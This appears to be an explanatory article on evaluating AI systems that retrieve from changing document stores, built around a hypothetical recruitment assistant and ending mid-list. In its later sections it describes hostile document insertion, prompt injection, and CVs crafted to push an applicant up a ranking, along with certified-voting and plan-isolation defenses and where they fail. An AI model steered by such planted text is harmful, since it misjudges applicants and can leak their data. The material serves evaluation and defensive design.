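# Evaluating AI systems that read a changing document store

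## How documents enter an AI system's behaviour, and how they change

Many AI systems fetch documents as they answer questions or carry out tasks. A company's staff assistant searches the policy library, an email assistant reads the inbox, and a research assistant searches the web. Any such collection outside the language model is a document store. Developers usually test these systems before anyone relies on them, but other people continue to add, correct and remove documents afterwards. A system's answers can therefore change even if its model, instructions and code have stayed the same since the test.

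A pre-deployment evaluation tests a system before it goes into use, to confirm how it will perform. A conformity assessment shows whether a product meets its legal requirements before anyone sells or uses it. Both definitions draw on those in the European Union's AI Act, available on the European Commission's *Article 3* page. The Act distinguishes "testing data", which are used to check a system before it reaches the market, from "input data", which a system receives or acquires and turns into an output, such as a document it fetches a year after the test.

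A hypothetical recruitment assistant at a mid-sized employer ranks the applicants for each vacancy and gives the recruiter a short reason for each ranking. The policy library holds the employer's rules on which posts need a licence or a degree, how to treat gaps in employment, and what adjustments to offer disabled applicants. The inbox holds the applications, with CVs, covering letters and references. The assistant also searches the web, for instance to check that a former employer exists or that a professional body lists the applicant as a member.

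Real systems do all of this. The examples of high-risk AI on the European Commission's *Employment* page include a tool that ranks CVs against job descriptions, one that searches job boards and social media for candidates, and one that runs background checks using online information. *AI-Driven Decision-Making System for Hiring Process* (Filatova and Zelenchuk, 2025) presents a hiring assistant that combines CVs, screening answers and code assignments with checks against public data.

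### From a question to an answer

Most systems that consult a document store use some form of retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). They fetch documents relevant to a question and give both the documents and the question to a language model. Lewis, Perez and colleagues introduced the name in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (2020), and their design is still a clear example of these steps.

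Before the system received any questions, Lewis and colleagues split every article in a December 2018 copy of Wikipedia into 100-word pieces, 21 million in all. A neural network called the document encoder turned each piece into a vector, a long list of numbers that represents its content. The researchers stored the vectors in an index, a data structure for finding the best matches for a given vector without comparing it with all 21 million.

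When a question arrives, another encoder turns it into a vector too. The retriever, the component that picks which documents the model sees, scores each piece by how well its vector matches the question's (the inner product of the two) and passes on the k best. Lewis and colleagues trained their system with k at 5 or 10. The language model then produces an answer from the question and the retrieved text. In the simpler of their two versions, the probability of an answer is a weighted sum over the top k passages:

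p(answer | question) ≈ Σ p(passage | question) × p(answer | question, passage)

This example applies the formula to invented numbers. A recruiter asks the assistant whether a warehouse supervisor needs a forklift licence. With k = 2, the retriever gives weight 0.6 to the current job rule and 0.4 to an old general guide. The model would answer "yes" with probability 0.9 given the job rule and 0.2 given the old guide. The overall probability of a "yes" is therefore 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.62.

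Most current systems drop the weighted sum and place all k passages in one prompt, the text that the model receives. They keep the rest of the sequence and add to it. *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) divides the sequence into six stages: the raw sources, indexing, retrieval (often with a second sorting of the candidates), assembly of the prompt, generation, and delivery of the response. An edit to a document takes effect in the first four stages, before the model generates any text.

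Lewis and colleagues saw an advantage in being able to update a system's knowledge by replacing its index, without retraining the model. They also described the store as "human-writable" because it consists of ordinary text. For evaluators, this means that the system's answers can change without a new software version to prompt another test.

A snapshot is the exact contents of a document store and its search index at one moment. The definition includes the index because the same documents can yield different passages if an operator cuts them into longer pieces, switches to another encoder, or uses a faster, less exact search. The index can also lag behind the documents. If staff revise a policy on Monday and the index isn't rebuilt until Friday, the assistant works from the old text for four days.

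### Agents that search, read mail and keep notes

The system above searches once and answers. An agent is a language model that takes several steps and can use tools such as search, email or a browser. In *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents*, Zhao and Wei (2026) use "recruiting agent" only for a system that keeps track of a case, makes observations through tools and adapts its next step to what it finds. They call it "action-capable" only if it can also, under explicit authority, change an external system or start consequential communication.

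The recruitment assistant is an agent in the basic sense that each of its queries depends on the text it has already retrieved. For example, when it opens an application and finds a foreign diploma, it searches the library for the rule on foreign diplomas and then searches the web for the college that issued this one. A changed document can therefore alter which documents the agent looks for next. Ning and Li (2026), in *Same Agent, Different Answers*, point out that a difference at one retrieval may spread through the rest of the run, or later steps may correct it. Unlike a search result, a mail message arrives without any query from the system, and its arrival may start the run.

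Some agents also write. The documentation for Anthropic's *Memory tool* describes a directory of files that persists between sessions. The company's Claude models can create, read, update and delete the files, and they check the directory before starting a task. The developer's own application carries out the file operations on storage that it controls. Du (2026), in *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents*, puts the general pattern into two equations, given here in words:

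action = policy(input, what the agent reads from memory, goals)

next memory = update(memory, input, action, feedback, reward)

Plain RAG has an equivalent of the action equation but not of the memory equation. When an agent keeps notes, its own behaviour also changes the document store.

### What an evaluation holds fixed

All of this fits into one expression. Let q be the question or task, m the model together with its prompt, code and settings, R the retriever, and Dₜ the snapshot of the document store at time t. The answer is then

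A = f(q, m, R(q, Dₜ))

Language models usually pick their words partly at random, so f gives a range of likely answers rather than one. For an agent, the expression applies again at every step, and q includes the results of earlier steps.

A pre-deployment evaluation fixes m, R and the snapshot, D₀, and varies q across test questions that the evaluator has chosen. After release, users choose the questions and t increases, while m and R stay the same until the developer or a supplier changes them. If the recruiter repeats a test question a year later, the answer can differ even if q, m and R are unchanged, because the document store has changed from D₀ to Dₜ.

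Ning and Li's definition of "the same agent" is usefully strict. They hold fixed the requested model identifier, the prompt, the retrieval policy, the number of documents the retriever passes on, how those documents appear in the prompt, and any generation settings the supplier exposes. They call this agent, paired with a particular document collection, a "deployed snapshot". (Here, "snapshot" alone means only the documents.) The word "requested" matters because a customer who asks a supplier for a model by name cannot always tell whether the software behind that name has changed.

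How firmly an evaluator can fix D₀ depends on the store. Copying a policy library and its index is routine. Nobody can copy the whole web, so an evaluator can at most save the pages that the assistant fetched during the test. Those pages are enough to replay the same runs, but not a run in which the assistant requests a page outside the saved set. A notes folder is difficult for a different reason. If it is empty when the evaluation starts, D₀ contains none of the notes that will later shape the answers, because they do not exist yet.

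### Five kinds of change in a document store

*Growth* means that people add documents and take none away. The old passages keep their text and, in a vector index, their match with the question, but the retriever still passes on only k passages. Suppose staff add a guide for seasonal sites, and one passage in it scores above both passages in the forklift case. With k at 2, the old general guide drops out. If the weights are now 0.7 for the new passage and 0.3 for the job rule, and the new passage alone would produce a "yes" with probability 0.1, the chance of a "yes" falls from 0.62 to 0.34, even though the job rule has not changed. Retrievers that match keywords usually give more weight to words that are rare in the collection, so new documents can also change how these retrievers rank the old ones relative to each other.

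*Revision* changes the text of documents already in the store. An edited passage gets a new vector, so the retriever may stop returning it for questions it used to answer and start returning it for others. Duplicates make this worse. If human resources corrects a rule on the intranet but forgets the PDF handbook, the store holds both versions of the rule and the retriever may return either.

*Deletion* can lead a retriever to return an irrelevant passage in place of the deleted one. Unless its designers have set a minimum score, a retriever that returns the top k passages will do so whether or not any of them is relevant. When staff remove an expired policy on overseas qualifications, the next-ranked passage takes its place, perhaps one on overseas travel. The model then answers from that passage or from what it learned in training.

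In a *hostile insertion*, somebody writes or alters a document to make the system answer or act wrongly. The store changes in the same way as in growth or revision, but the attacker can tailor the text to likely questions so that the retriever picks it, and can word it to push the answer in a chosen direction, sometimes with a passage that the system treats as an instruction (prompt injection). Xu and colleagues see the central problem as the attacker's ability to do this without tampering with the model or the prompt that the user sees. Text that an attacker plants before retrieval also stays in the store, where it can affect later questions and sessions.

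*Notes written by the system itself* can make the store drift without any external source of error. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Cleaning and Captured Anyway*, describe how an agent writes a wrong entry, later retrieves it, relies on it and writes it down again. They consider a store that only grows, in which true entries can dilute a false one but nothing removes it. Du considers a design that summarises, merges, resolves contradictions and sometimes deletes. That design can remove an error, but after a few rounds of summarising it can also lose a rare but important instruction. *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (2026) uses the term "memory drift" for the gradual departure of stored knowledge from the truth, and names lossy summarising as a main cause of one form of it.

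*Procedure Inference as Memory* (Bodigutla, Zhang and colleagues at LinkedIn, 2026) distinguishes what a hiring assistant has observed from what it has inferred. If a recruiter rejects three applicants who happen to live far away, the assistant has observed the rejections but might infer that the recruiter prefers local applicants. That inference is quite possibly wrong, and if the assistant saves it, it may affect every later ranking.

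### Changes in the right answers, the questions and the model

Researchers use "drift" to mean several things. Here it means change over time in the documents, the questions or the right answers, but not in the model. Each of these can change independently, and an evaluator who doesn't distinguish between them will misread the results.

The right answer to a question can change while the documents stay the same. If the government raises the minimum age for forklift drivers, the right answer changes on the day the law takes effect, but the library stays the same until someone edits it. Until then, the assistant gives the same answer it gave in the test, which is now wrong. If human resources rewrites the whole library in plainer language, every document changes but the right answers do not. *Still Fresh?* (2026), a study of test collections for retrievers, makes the same distinction for Wikipedia,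 where the information may change over time and "even the answer to a question may evolve".

Liu, Cao and Li (2026), in *RAG or Learning?*, point out that training gives a model a fixed picture of the world, while officials change roles, governments revise policies and companies replace their heads. They record each fact as a subject, a relation, an object and a timestamp. In their example, the title of world's richest person passes to Larry Ellison on 10 September 2025 and back to Elon Musk the next day. A test question about who holds that title has no right answer until the evaluator attaches a date to it. The same is true of many ordinary questions about hiring rules.

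The questions change when the employer advertises its first posts abroad, or when applicants start to send video portfolios instead of letters. The model changes when the developer upgrades it or the supplier alters it without changing its name. An evaluator who has saved a snapshot of the document store can test for this last kind of change by rerunning the old questions on it. Any difference beyond the ordinary variation between runs must then come from the model or the software around it.

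### Who can write to each store

The recruitment assistant's stores differ in how quickly they change, and at least as much in who can add text to them. The table includes a notes folder, which a version of the assistant with memory would have.

| Document store | Who can write to it | How it usually changes |
|---|---|---|
| Policy library | Authorised staff | Slowly, mostly by revision and deletion |
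| Inbox | Anyone who applies | Daily, by growth |
| Web | Anyone | Constantly, in every way |
| Notes folder | The assistant | With each session, by its own writing |

How far an evaluation can be trusted later depends on who can change the documents and why, as well as on how fast the documents change. A library that twenty staff members edit every day may change faster than the inbox of an employer with few vacancies. But the staff mostly want the assistant to apply the rules correctly, while every applicant has a personal interest in the ranking and can try to manipulate it just by sending a CV. An applicant can also write a web page that the assistant will later consult to check the CV.

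Operators can set some of the permissions that control whether an agent can read or write to a store. Anthropic's product page *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents* describes an arrangement in which agents can only read a store shared across the organisation, but can both read and write to individual users' stores. A log records which agent and session each memory came from, and developers can return to an earlier version.

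However, permissions apply to stores, and text moves between them. For example, a recruiter might save an applicant's attachment to the policy library as a model of a good reference, or the assistant might summarise a web page about a college in its notes. According to the table, only the assistant can write to the notes folder, but the folder now contains a stranger's claims in the assistant's words. A log entry that identifies the session helps, but the evaluator still has to find out what the assistant had read in that session and who wrote it.

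## What can be inferred from a test on one snapshot

A test on one snapshot gives a failure rate for a sample of cases. Standard statistical methods can use that rate to estimate the failure rate across all the cases the system could have met on the same snapshot. Estimating the rate on later snapshots is harder because it requires assumptions about documents that nobody has written yet.

### The failure rate at time t

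The evaluator first gives each possible answer a loss between 0 (right) and 1 (as wrong as possible). If the question is whether a post needs a forklift licence, the loss is either 0 or 1. A ranking that puts one unqualified applicant slightly too high might have a loss of 0.3.

Let d stand for the set of documents that the retriever returns, and ℓ(q, d) for the model's average loss when it answers question q from those documents. The failure rate at time t is then

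Fₜ = average over q of Σ Pₜ(d | q) × ℓ(q, d)

Here Pₜ(d | q) is the probability that the retriever returns the set d for question q from the snapshot Dₜ, and the sum runs over all possible sets. Many retrievers always return the same set for a given question and snapshot, so that set has probability 1. The probabilities matter more when a web search engine varies its results or an agent words its queries differently from run to run.

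For an agent, d covers everything it reads during a run, and the evaluator must decide whether to score the whole run or only its result. *ToolChain-CRC* (Opoku and Banahene, 2026) adds the rate of runs with a visibly wrong result to the rate of runs whose result looks right although an earlier retrieval or tool call went wrong. If the recruitment assistant rejects an unqualified applicant by applying an expired rule, the decision is right and a result-only score records no failure, but the same mistake could produce a wrong decision about the next applicant.

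### No failures in 3,000 trials

Suppose the assistant gets through 3,000 test cases without a failure. If its true failure rate is p and the cases are independent, the probability of such a clean run is (1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰. That probability drops to 5% when

(1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/3,000 = 0.1%

A system that fails more often than once in 1,000 cases would get through 3,000 cases without a failure less than one time in 20, so a clean run of that length puts the 95% upper limit on the failure rate at 0.1%. The rule of three approximates this limit as 3/n when n trials produce no failures. A single failure in the 3,000 cases would raise the limit to about 0.16%.

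Drug-safety specialists use the rule when a trial shows no cases of a side effect. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, the rule also applies to subgroups, with n as the subgroup's size. If only 60 of the assistant's 3,000 test cases involved an overseas diploma, the limit for those cases is 3/60, or 5%.

The rule depends on conditions that a document-reading system meets poorly. *Deriving a frequentist conservative confidence bound for probability of failure per demand* (Bishop and Povyakalo, 2016) lists those in IEC 61508, an international safety standard. Among other things, the test cases must have the same distribution as the cases in use, the tests must be independent with respect to the cause of a failure, and the tester must be able to detect any failure. The paper is about software that shuts down a nuclear reactor. This software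 normally resets after each shutdown, which makes the tests independent. The right response to a simulated emergency is also easy to specify, while the right ranking of 40 applicants is much less clear.

It is also doubtful that the test results are independent. If 300 test questions depend on one policy page, a mistake in that page can make all 300 fail together. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) offers a way to include doubts about independence in the calculation. Claims about later snapshots face a more basic difficulty, because 3,000 questions put to one policy library still test only one library. After one passed snapshot, the 95% upper limit on the share of future snapshots that would make the assistant fail its test is 95%. Lowering that limit to 5% would take 59 independent snapshots,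 all passed, and successive versions of the same library are far from independent.

Bishop and Povyakalo also calculate what happens when the mix of cases changes after the test. They divide the cases into classes, where class i has nᵢ failure-free tests and makes up a share pᵢ of actual use. At 95% confidence, and provided the class that sets the limit has had at least three tests, the upper limit is approximately

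largest value of pᵢ/nᵢ × 3

In one numerical example, 3,000 tests cover five classes without a failure, but only six of the tests are from one class. If the mix of classes in use matches the mix in the tests, the upper limit on the failure rate is 0.1%. If the rarely tested class grows from 0.2% of use to 10.2%, the limit rises to 4%. The approximate formula, which is conservative, gives 5.1%. Adding 300 tests of that class beforehand would have kept the limit to about 0.2%.

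Bishop and Povyakalo note that the method works for any division of a program's inputs into non-overlapping classes, so a class could be a kind of document. If a tenth of the assistant's cases come to involve video transcripts, which were absent from the test, the upper limit on its overall failure rate is at least 10%, however well it did on everything else. The calculation assumes that the failure probability within each class stays the same. For policy pages, that means next year's pages must be no harder for the assistant than this year's.

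### From one snapshot to another

A method's statistical guarantee can depend on the documents available when it was calibrated. In *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain*, Badshah, Emami and Sajjad (2026) use one language model to judge whether another's answers are right. If the judge's confidence is too low, it searches the web and tries again, and if its confidence is still too low, it abstains. They choose the confidence thresholds on cases with known answers, using the Clopper–Pearson method, an exact version of the calculation above that also allows for failures. For any fixed pair of thresholds, this gives a high-confidence upper limit on the error rate among accepted verdicts. The proof treats each verdict as a fixed function of the question, the answer under review and the correct answer, but a verdict that uses a web search also depends on what was on the web that day. Strictly, then, the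 guarantee covers the web as it stood during calibration.

To see how far the failure rate can move, hold the questions, the model and the right answers fixed. Only the retrieval probabilities change:

Fₜ − F₀ = average over q of Σ [Pₜ(d | q) − P₀(d | q)] × ℓ(q, d)

For a single question, some sets of documents have become more likely and others less likely. Both lists of probabilities add up to 1, so the total gain equals the total loss. Call this amount δ(q). The failure rate for that question rises most if the model always fails on the sets that gained probability and never fails on the sets that lost it. In that case it rises by exactly δ(q). In the opposite case it falls by δ(q). Averaging over questions gives the bound:

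|Fₜ − F₀| ≤ average over q of δ(q)

δ(q) is the total variation distance between the old and new distributions over sets of retrieved documents. This is the share of probability that has to move between sets to turn the old distribution into the new one. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they have no set in common.

Suppose the assistant checks a college on the web, and the search engine returns one of three sets of pages:

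| Pages retrieved | Probability at the test | Probability a year later | Failure probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| College site and official register | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.05 |
| College site and news article | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.10 |
| College site and forum thread | 0 | 0.2 | Unknown |

The register has lost 0.2 of the probability to the forum thread, so the distance is 0.2. The failure rate at the test was 0.7 × 0.05 + 0.3 × 0.10 = 6.5%. A year later it is 5.5% plus 0.2 times the unknown failure rate on the forum thread, so it lies between 5.5% and 25.5%. The bound is slightly higher, at 26.5%, because it allows for the worst case on the old pages as well as the new ones.

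The classic version of this result is in *A theory of learning from different domains* (Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues, 2010), which studies classifiers that learn from one kind of data and are then used on another, such as a spam filter moved to a new user's mail. Its theorem shows that the error on the new data is at most the error on the old data, plus a distance between the two input distributions, plus a term for changes in the right answers. This distance is twice the total variation distance. The doubling is unnecessary for a loss between 0 and 1, as the argument above shows, and *Lecture 2* (Tian, 2024) states the result without it. For a system with a document store, the input is the question together with the retrieved documents.

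### Why the bound is often empty

If a retriever always returns the same set for the same question and snapshot, δ(q) is 0 when the set is unchanged and 1 when anything in it differs. The average is then the share of questions whose retrieved set has changed. With k = 10, replacing the tenth passage or correcting a spelling mistake in one passage counts as much as replacing all ten.

Once every question's set of documents has changed, the distance is 1 and the bound no longer limits the failure rate. Most answers may still stay the same in substance. When Ning and Li enlarged a web collection, no question kept the same eight documents, but the old and new answers agreed in substance 79% of the time on one set of questions and 95% on another.

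Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues objected that this distance inflates the bound because it counts every difference between the distributions, including those that could never cause an error. They added that nobody can estimate it accurately from finite samples of arbitrary distributions. They instead used a coarser distance that counts only differences on which classifiers from a limited family could disagree, and that an evaluator can estimate from unlabelled samples.

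The remedy helps little in practice with language models. The improved bound includes a sampling term that grows with the VC dimension, a measure of how flexible the family of classifiers is. With a VC dimension of 1,000 and 10,000 unlabelled samples from each distribution, that term alone is about 5.6, which makes the bound uninformative because no error rate can exceed 1. Large neural networks generally have much higher VC dimensions. An evaluator who cares about only one fixed model could narrow the family to that model. The only difference that matters then is how often the model fails under the old and new distributions, and measuring that requires testing it again with known right answers.

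A coarse distance can also be falsely reassuring. *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Luu and colleagues, 2010) gives an example with points on a line. The old cases are at odd positions, where the right answer is always 0, and the new cases are at even positions, where it is always 1. No point's right answer has changed, and the coarse distance can be made as small as one likes, but the best simple rule for the old cases fails on nearly all the new ones. Total variation correctly shows a large difference here. It equals 1 because the two sets of points don't overlap.

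Text has much the same problem. "A licence is required" and "a licence is no longer required" may well have similar vectors but call for opposite answers. Finding that the library's vectors have barely changed since the test is therefore only limited evidence that the test results still hold.

### How sensitive the model is to its documents

A useful inference needs one more quantity. Let s be the most that swapping one retrieved set for another can change the failure probability on any question. The bound then becomes

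|Fₜ − F₀| ≤ s × average over q of δ(q)

Setting s = 1 gives the original bound. If s were 0.1, the failure rate in the college example could rise by at most 2 percentage points, or 10 with a complete turnover of documents.

We can't derive s from theory, because it depends on how a particular model weighs its documents against what it learned in training. *RAGStress* (2026) treats this weighing as a black box, degrading the retrieved documents in controlled ways and measuring how accuracy changes. One of its hypotheses is that two systems with similar accuracy without documents can perform very differently with corrupted ones. If so, an evaluator can't use a value of s measured on another model, even if the two models seem equally knowledgeable.

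Such experiments usually give an average over the documents the researchers tried, whereas s is a maximum over all documents. Using the average in place of s means assuming that later documents will resemble the ones tried. That seems reasonable for a policy library with careful editors, but much less so for an inbox.

Another approach lets small changes count for less than large ones. Opoku and Banahene assume that an agent's risk is Lipschitz, meaning that it can change by no more than a fixed amount for each unit of distance between the old runs and the new. A corrected spelling mistake can then change the risk only slightly. But a few words can reverse the right action, as in the licence example, so the fixed amount may have to be large. Opoku and Banahene also weight past runs by their similarity to the current one and report an effective sample size. If only 20 of 1,000 calibration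 runs resemble the present case, the effective sample size is about 20.

*C-RAG* (2024) gives an idea of how much change such calculations can handle. It certifies an upper bound on the risk of a RAG system when users' inputs shift away from the calibration data. The bound rises linearly with the Hellinger distance, another measure of how far apart two distributions are, and is informative only up to a distance of 0.2. If the Hellinger distance is scaled from 0 to 1, as is usual, this corresponds to a total variation distance of at most 0.28.

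Safety engineers can give old evidence less weight without discarding it. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, consider a self-driving car that has driven safely in winter and now faces summer. The assessor is 90% confident that summer is no worse, partly because difficult scenarios make up 9% of summer driving and 14% of winter driving. In their numerical example, 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios count as much as about 120 summer ones, and each further winter scenario adds less. An employer might defend a similar belief that its policy library is no worse than before, but it would need comparable evidence about the new pages.

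### What the test cases represent

Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee (2026) reach a similar conclusion without formulas in *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation*. They argue that a benchmark average is not a guarantee unless somebody can justify the assumptions that connect the test data to future use. They think such a justification is sometimes possible for a narrow, well-defined workflow. They want regulators to require explicit limits on the tasks, populations, languages, interfaces, tools and model versions that a claim covers. For a system that reads a document store, those limits should also include the snapshot.

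Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, draws on a puzzle by the philosopher Nelson Goodman. Every emerald examined so far is green, but it is also "grue", a word for things that are green if first examined before a certain future date and blue if first examined later. The evidence fits both descriptions equally well, but they imply different colors for emeralds first examined after that date.

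A March test of the recruitment assistant has a similar limit. Every result may fit both the claim that the assistant applies the employer's current rules and the claim that it gives the answers that were right in March. More questions on the March snapshot won't show which claim is true, but editing a rule and checking whether the answer changes to match will. Reynolds lists such deliberate variation among the main sources of support for extending a result.

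Evaluators also need to keep the right records. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) argues that decisions about logging and what counts as a failure determine what anyone can conclude later. For example, an evaluator who saves only the answers can't work out afterwards how many retrieved sets have changed.

### When the right answers change

If right answers can change, the bound needs another term:

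Fₜ ≤ F₀ + average over q of δ(q) + c

where c is the share of cases whose right answer has changed. Suppose a new law changes the right answer to 40 of 1,000 equally common questions. If nobody edits the library, the distance is 0, but the failure rate can still rise by 4 percentage points.

If human resources updates the library at once and the assistant follows the new text, the failure rate might not rise at all. But the bound now allows a rise of 8 points, because it adds 4 for the changed documents to 4 for the changed answers even though the two changes cancel out. An evaluator who reruns the test with the old answer key would also count 40 correct answers as failures.

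Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues expected changes in the right answers to be small in practice. That is a risky assumption for a document store, since people often edit documents because the facts or rules have changed.

### When an adversary picks the document

So far, the failure rate has been an average over the documents that the retriever happens to return. An adversary chooses the document, so the relevant figure is the worst case:

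W = average over q of the largest ℓ(q, d) that an attacker can bring about

The failure rate on a snapshot can be far lower than the rate after the documents change. Suppose that a certain phrase sends any CV to the top of the ranking, and that it appears by chance in one ordinary CV in a million. A test on 3,000 ordinary CVs has a 99.7% chance of missing it. If the test finds no failures, the rule of three gives an upper limit of 0.1% on the failure rate, which is correct for ordinary CVs. But if applicants learn the phrase and 5% of them use it, the assistant fails on all of those CVs, and the overall failure rate is at least 5%.

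The total variation bound still holds when an attacker adds documents, because it already assumes the worst about every new document. If hostile documents reach the retrieved sets of at most 5% of questions, they can add at most 5 percentage points to the failure rate, whatever they contain. The bound depends on the share of questions affected, which may be much larger than the share of documents that are hostile. One page in a library of 10,000 could be retrieved for hundreds of different questions. The estimate of s from ordinary documents is no longer reliable, because an attacker looks for the documents that the experiment left out.

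The failure rate also depends on the unit counted. If one manipulated CV among 200 wins the job, the assistant has misjudged one applicant in 200 but has failed on the only vacancy. An evaluator can estimate W by searching for the most damaging documents, though a better attacker may find worse ones. An upper bound on W requires a proof that covers every document the attacker could write.

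## Guarantees that hold whatever the documents say

Two kinds of design allow a proof that holds whatever the documents say, because they limit what a document can do. In certified voting, a few documents can't overturn an answer that enough others support. In designs that separate planning from reading, documents supply data but can't add steps to the system's plan. Neither proof depends on the wording of the documents, so both can stay valid after the test snapshot is out of date. But they do depend on conditions that can change, such as how many documents are hostile and which sources the operator trusts.

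### How certified voting works

In ordinary RAG, a single hostile passage can affect how the model interprets all the others in the prompt. *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) introduces RobustRAG, which prevents this by having the model answer the question from each passage separately. A fixed procedure then combines the answers, using a majority vote for multiple-choice questions.

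Suppose the leading answer has a votes and the runner-up has b. Corrupting one document can at most turn a vote for the leader into a vote for the runner-up, which narrows the margin by two. After k′ such changes, the leader has a − k′ votes and the runner-up has b + k′. The leader is therefore certain to win if

a − b > 2k′

For example, the recruitment assistant retrieves ten web pages to check whether a college can award engineering degrees. Eight pages lead to "yes", one leads to "no", and one contains nothing relevant. The margin is seven votes, so the answer stays "yes" even if any three pages are corrupted, in the worst case by five votes to four. A fourth corrupted page could reverse the result.

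Xiang and colleagues state the condition slightly differently. They mainly consider an attacker who adds k′ passages, which push the k′ lowest-ranked ones out of the retrieved set. They count only the votes of the remaining k − k′ passages and require a margin greater than k′. If the three lowest-ranked pages in the example all led to "yes", five votes to one remain, and the margin of 4 is greater than 3. If the four lowest-ranked pages include the "no" and the irrelevant page, six votes to none remain, and the answer holds even if the attacker adds four pages. An attacker who can alter existing passages chooses which votes to remove, so the stricter 2k′ condition applies to the full vote.

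This improves on the total variation bound, which counted any change to a question's retrieved set as a complete change. With voting, if an answer stays the same when any three documents are corrupted, it can't change until more than three of the ten differ from those in the test. The model must give the same answer each time it reads the same passage, which Xiang and colleagues ensure by always taking the most probable next word.

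The same arithmetic works on a live vote. If today's vote is eight to one and at most three of today's ten pages are corrupted, replacing those three with honest pages would not change the winner. An operator can check this margin for every question without an answer key or the old snapshot, but can't tell from the vote whether three or fewer pages are corrupted.

Voting also delays corrections, because the proof covers any change to three documents, including a correct one. If human resources changes a rule but updates only three of the ten documents that state it, the old rule still wins if it led by eight votes to one before the update.

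### What the vote proves, and for how many questions

Xiang and colleagues ran their multiple-choice test on 100 questions, with ten passages from Google Search for each. With the small model Mistral-7B, the voting system answered 81% correctly. For 71% of the questions, they could prove that the answer would stay correct whatever an attacker put into one added passage. The figure was 59% if the attacker instead altered one of the existing passages. These percentages describe one snapshot, because calculating them requires the uncorrupted passages and the right answers. The same rule for reading a margin would apply a year later, but the margins themselves may be different.

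Free-text answers are harder to count, since "yes, with a licence" and "only licensed drivers" are different strings with the same meaning. One version of RobustRAG extracts keywords from each separate answer, keeps those that enough answers share, and asks the model to write a final answer from the keywords alone. A hostile passage can raise the count of any keyword by at most one. Evaluators can therefore list every set of keywords that could remain after an attack and check the answer each set produces. On short-answer questions from the same source, this version answered 71% correctly, but Xiang and colleagues could certify only 38% of the questions against one added passage.

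These guarantees hold only when useful, uncorrupted passages outnumber corrupted ones. When Xiang and colleagues allowed five corrupted passages out of ten, certified accuracy fell to zero. They also tested only questions that a single passage can answer.

The recruitment assistant meets the first requirement in only some of its work. An employer may state a rule in just one policy document. The other nine passages then contain no answer, so only one passage votes and a single edit can change the result. Nearly all the documents about an applicant's work history come from the applicant, so there may be no honest majority. Voting is better suited to public facts that many independent websites report. Even there, k′ counts documents rather than authors, so four pages published by one person count as four.

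### Later voting designs and their extra assumptions

Reading passages separately lowers accuracy, especially in longer answers. *ReliabilityRAG* (Shen, Imana and colleagues, 2025) measured this loss with GPT-4o-mini, ten passages per question and no attack. The first two columns below give the percentage of correct answers, and the last gives a score out of 100 from a language model judge.

| Design | RealtimeQA questions | Natural Questions | Written biographies |
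|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary RAG | 77 | 66.6 | 81 |
| RobustRAG, keyword version | 71 | 60.4 | 61.2 |
| ReliabilityRAG | 76 | 66 | 80.1 |

ReliabilityRAG recovers most of the loss. It also begins by generating a separate answer from each passage, but a second model then checks the answers for contradictions. The system finds the largest group of passages whose answers don't contradict each other and gives that whole group to the language model. If there is a tie, it prefers higher-ranked passages.

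The tradeoff is a weaker theorem. Shen and colleagues assume that at most a fifth of the passages are corrupted and that the contradiction detector rarely errs. If eight of ten passages are uncorrupted, the detector must wrongly report a contradiction between answers from two of those eight less than 6.25% of the time. Their detector's error rate on a standard test is about 9%, but that includes other kinds of mistake, so it doesn't show whether the detector meets this condition. The theorem also concerns large numbers of passages and gives no probability for ten.

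*PRA-RAG* (Tan, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) compares small groups of passages instead of single ones. Its guarantee requires more than half of all possible groups to be free of hostile text, which is stricter than requiring most passages to be clean. For example, ten passages form 120 groups of three. One hostile passage leaves 84 clean groups, but two leave only 56, which is less than half. The theorem limits how far an attacker can move the vector that represents the retrieved text, but not how wrong the answer can be.

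In *RAGSentinel*, Quan, Gao and colleagues (2026) discard passages that shift a separate model's internal state in an unusual direction. Their proof assumes that hostile passages are in the minority, that honest ones produce similar shifts, and that a measurable gap separates the two groups. They acknowledge that some false documents may not meet the last condition. This is a serious limitation for an evaluator, because the gap depends on what the documents say. Xu and colleagues warn that fluent hostile text, written to fit in with its neighbours, weakens assumptions of this kind. Only the plain vote gives a guarantee that does not depend on the documents' content.

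### Keeping documents out of the plan

An agent can do harm without giving a wrong answer, for instance by emailing applicants' data to a stranger. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti and colleagues, 2025) introduced CaMeL, a Google DeepMind design that addresses harmful actions directly. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes its parts clearly. A planner model sees the user's request but none of the documents, and writes the plan as a short program. A reader model extracts information from documents but has no tools. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and labels every value with its source and the people who may read it. Before each tool call, it checks those labels against the operator's policies and allows or blocks the call.

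*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) calls the resulting guarantee control-flow integrity. The system can only follow a plan determined by the user's instruction and other trusted information, such as tool descriptions. A document's contents can affect which of the plan's existing branches runs, but can't add a new one.

*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) describes six ways to build agents on this principle. In the simplest, the model chooses from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results. One case study is a CV-screening assistant that uses a separate model instance to turn each CV into scores or fixed fields before the candidates are compared.

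The recruitment assistant could combine that arrangement with CaMeL. Suppose a recruiter asks the assistant to score the applicants for a warehouse post and email the best five to Dana, the site manager.

1. The planner reads the request and the list of tools. It writes a program that opens each application, obtains the applicant's years of experience and licence status, computes a score, and emails the top five names to Dana.
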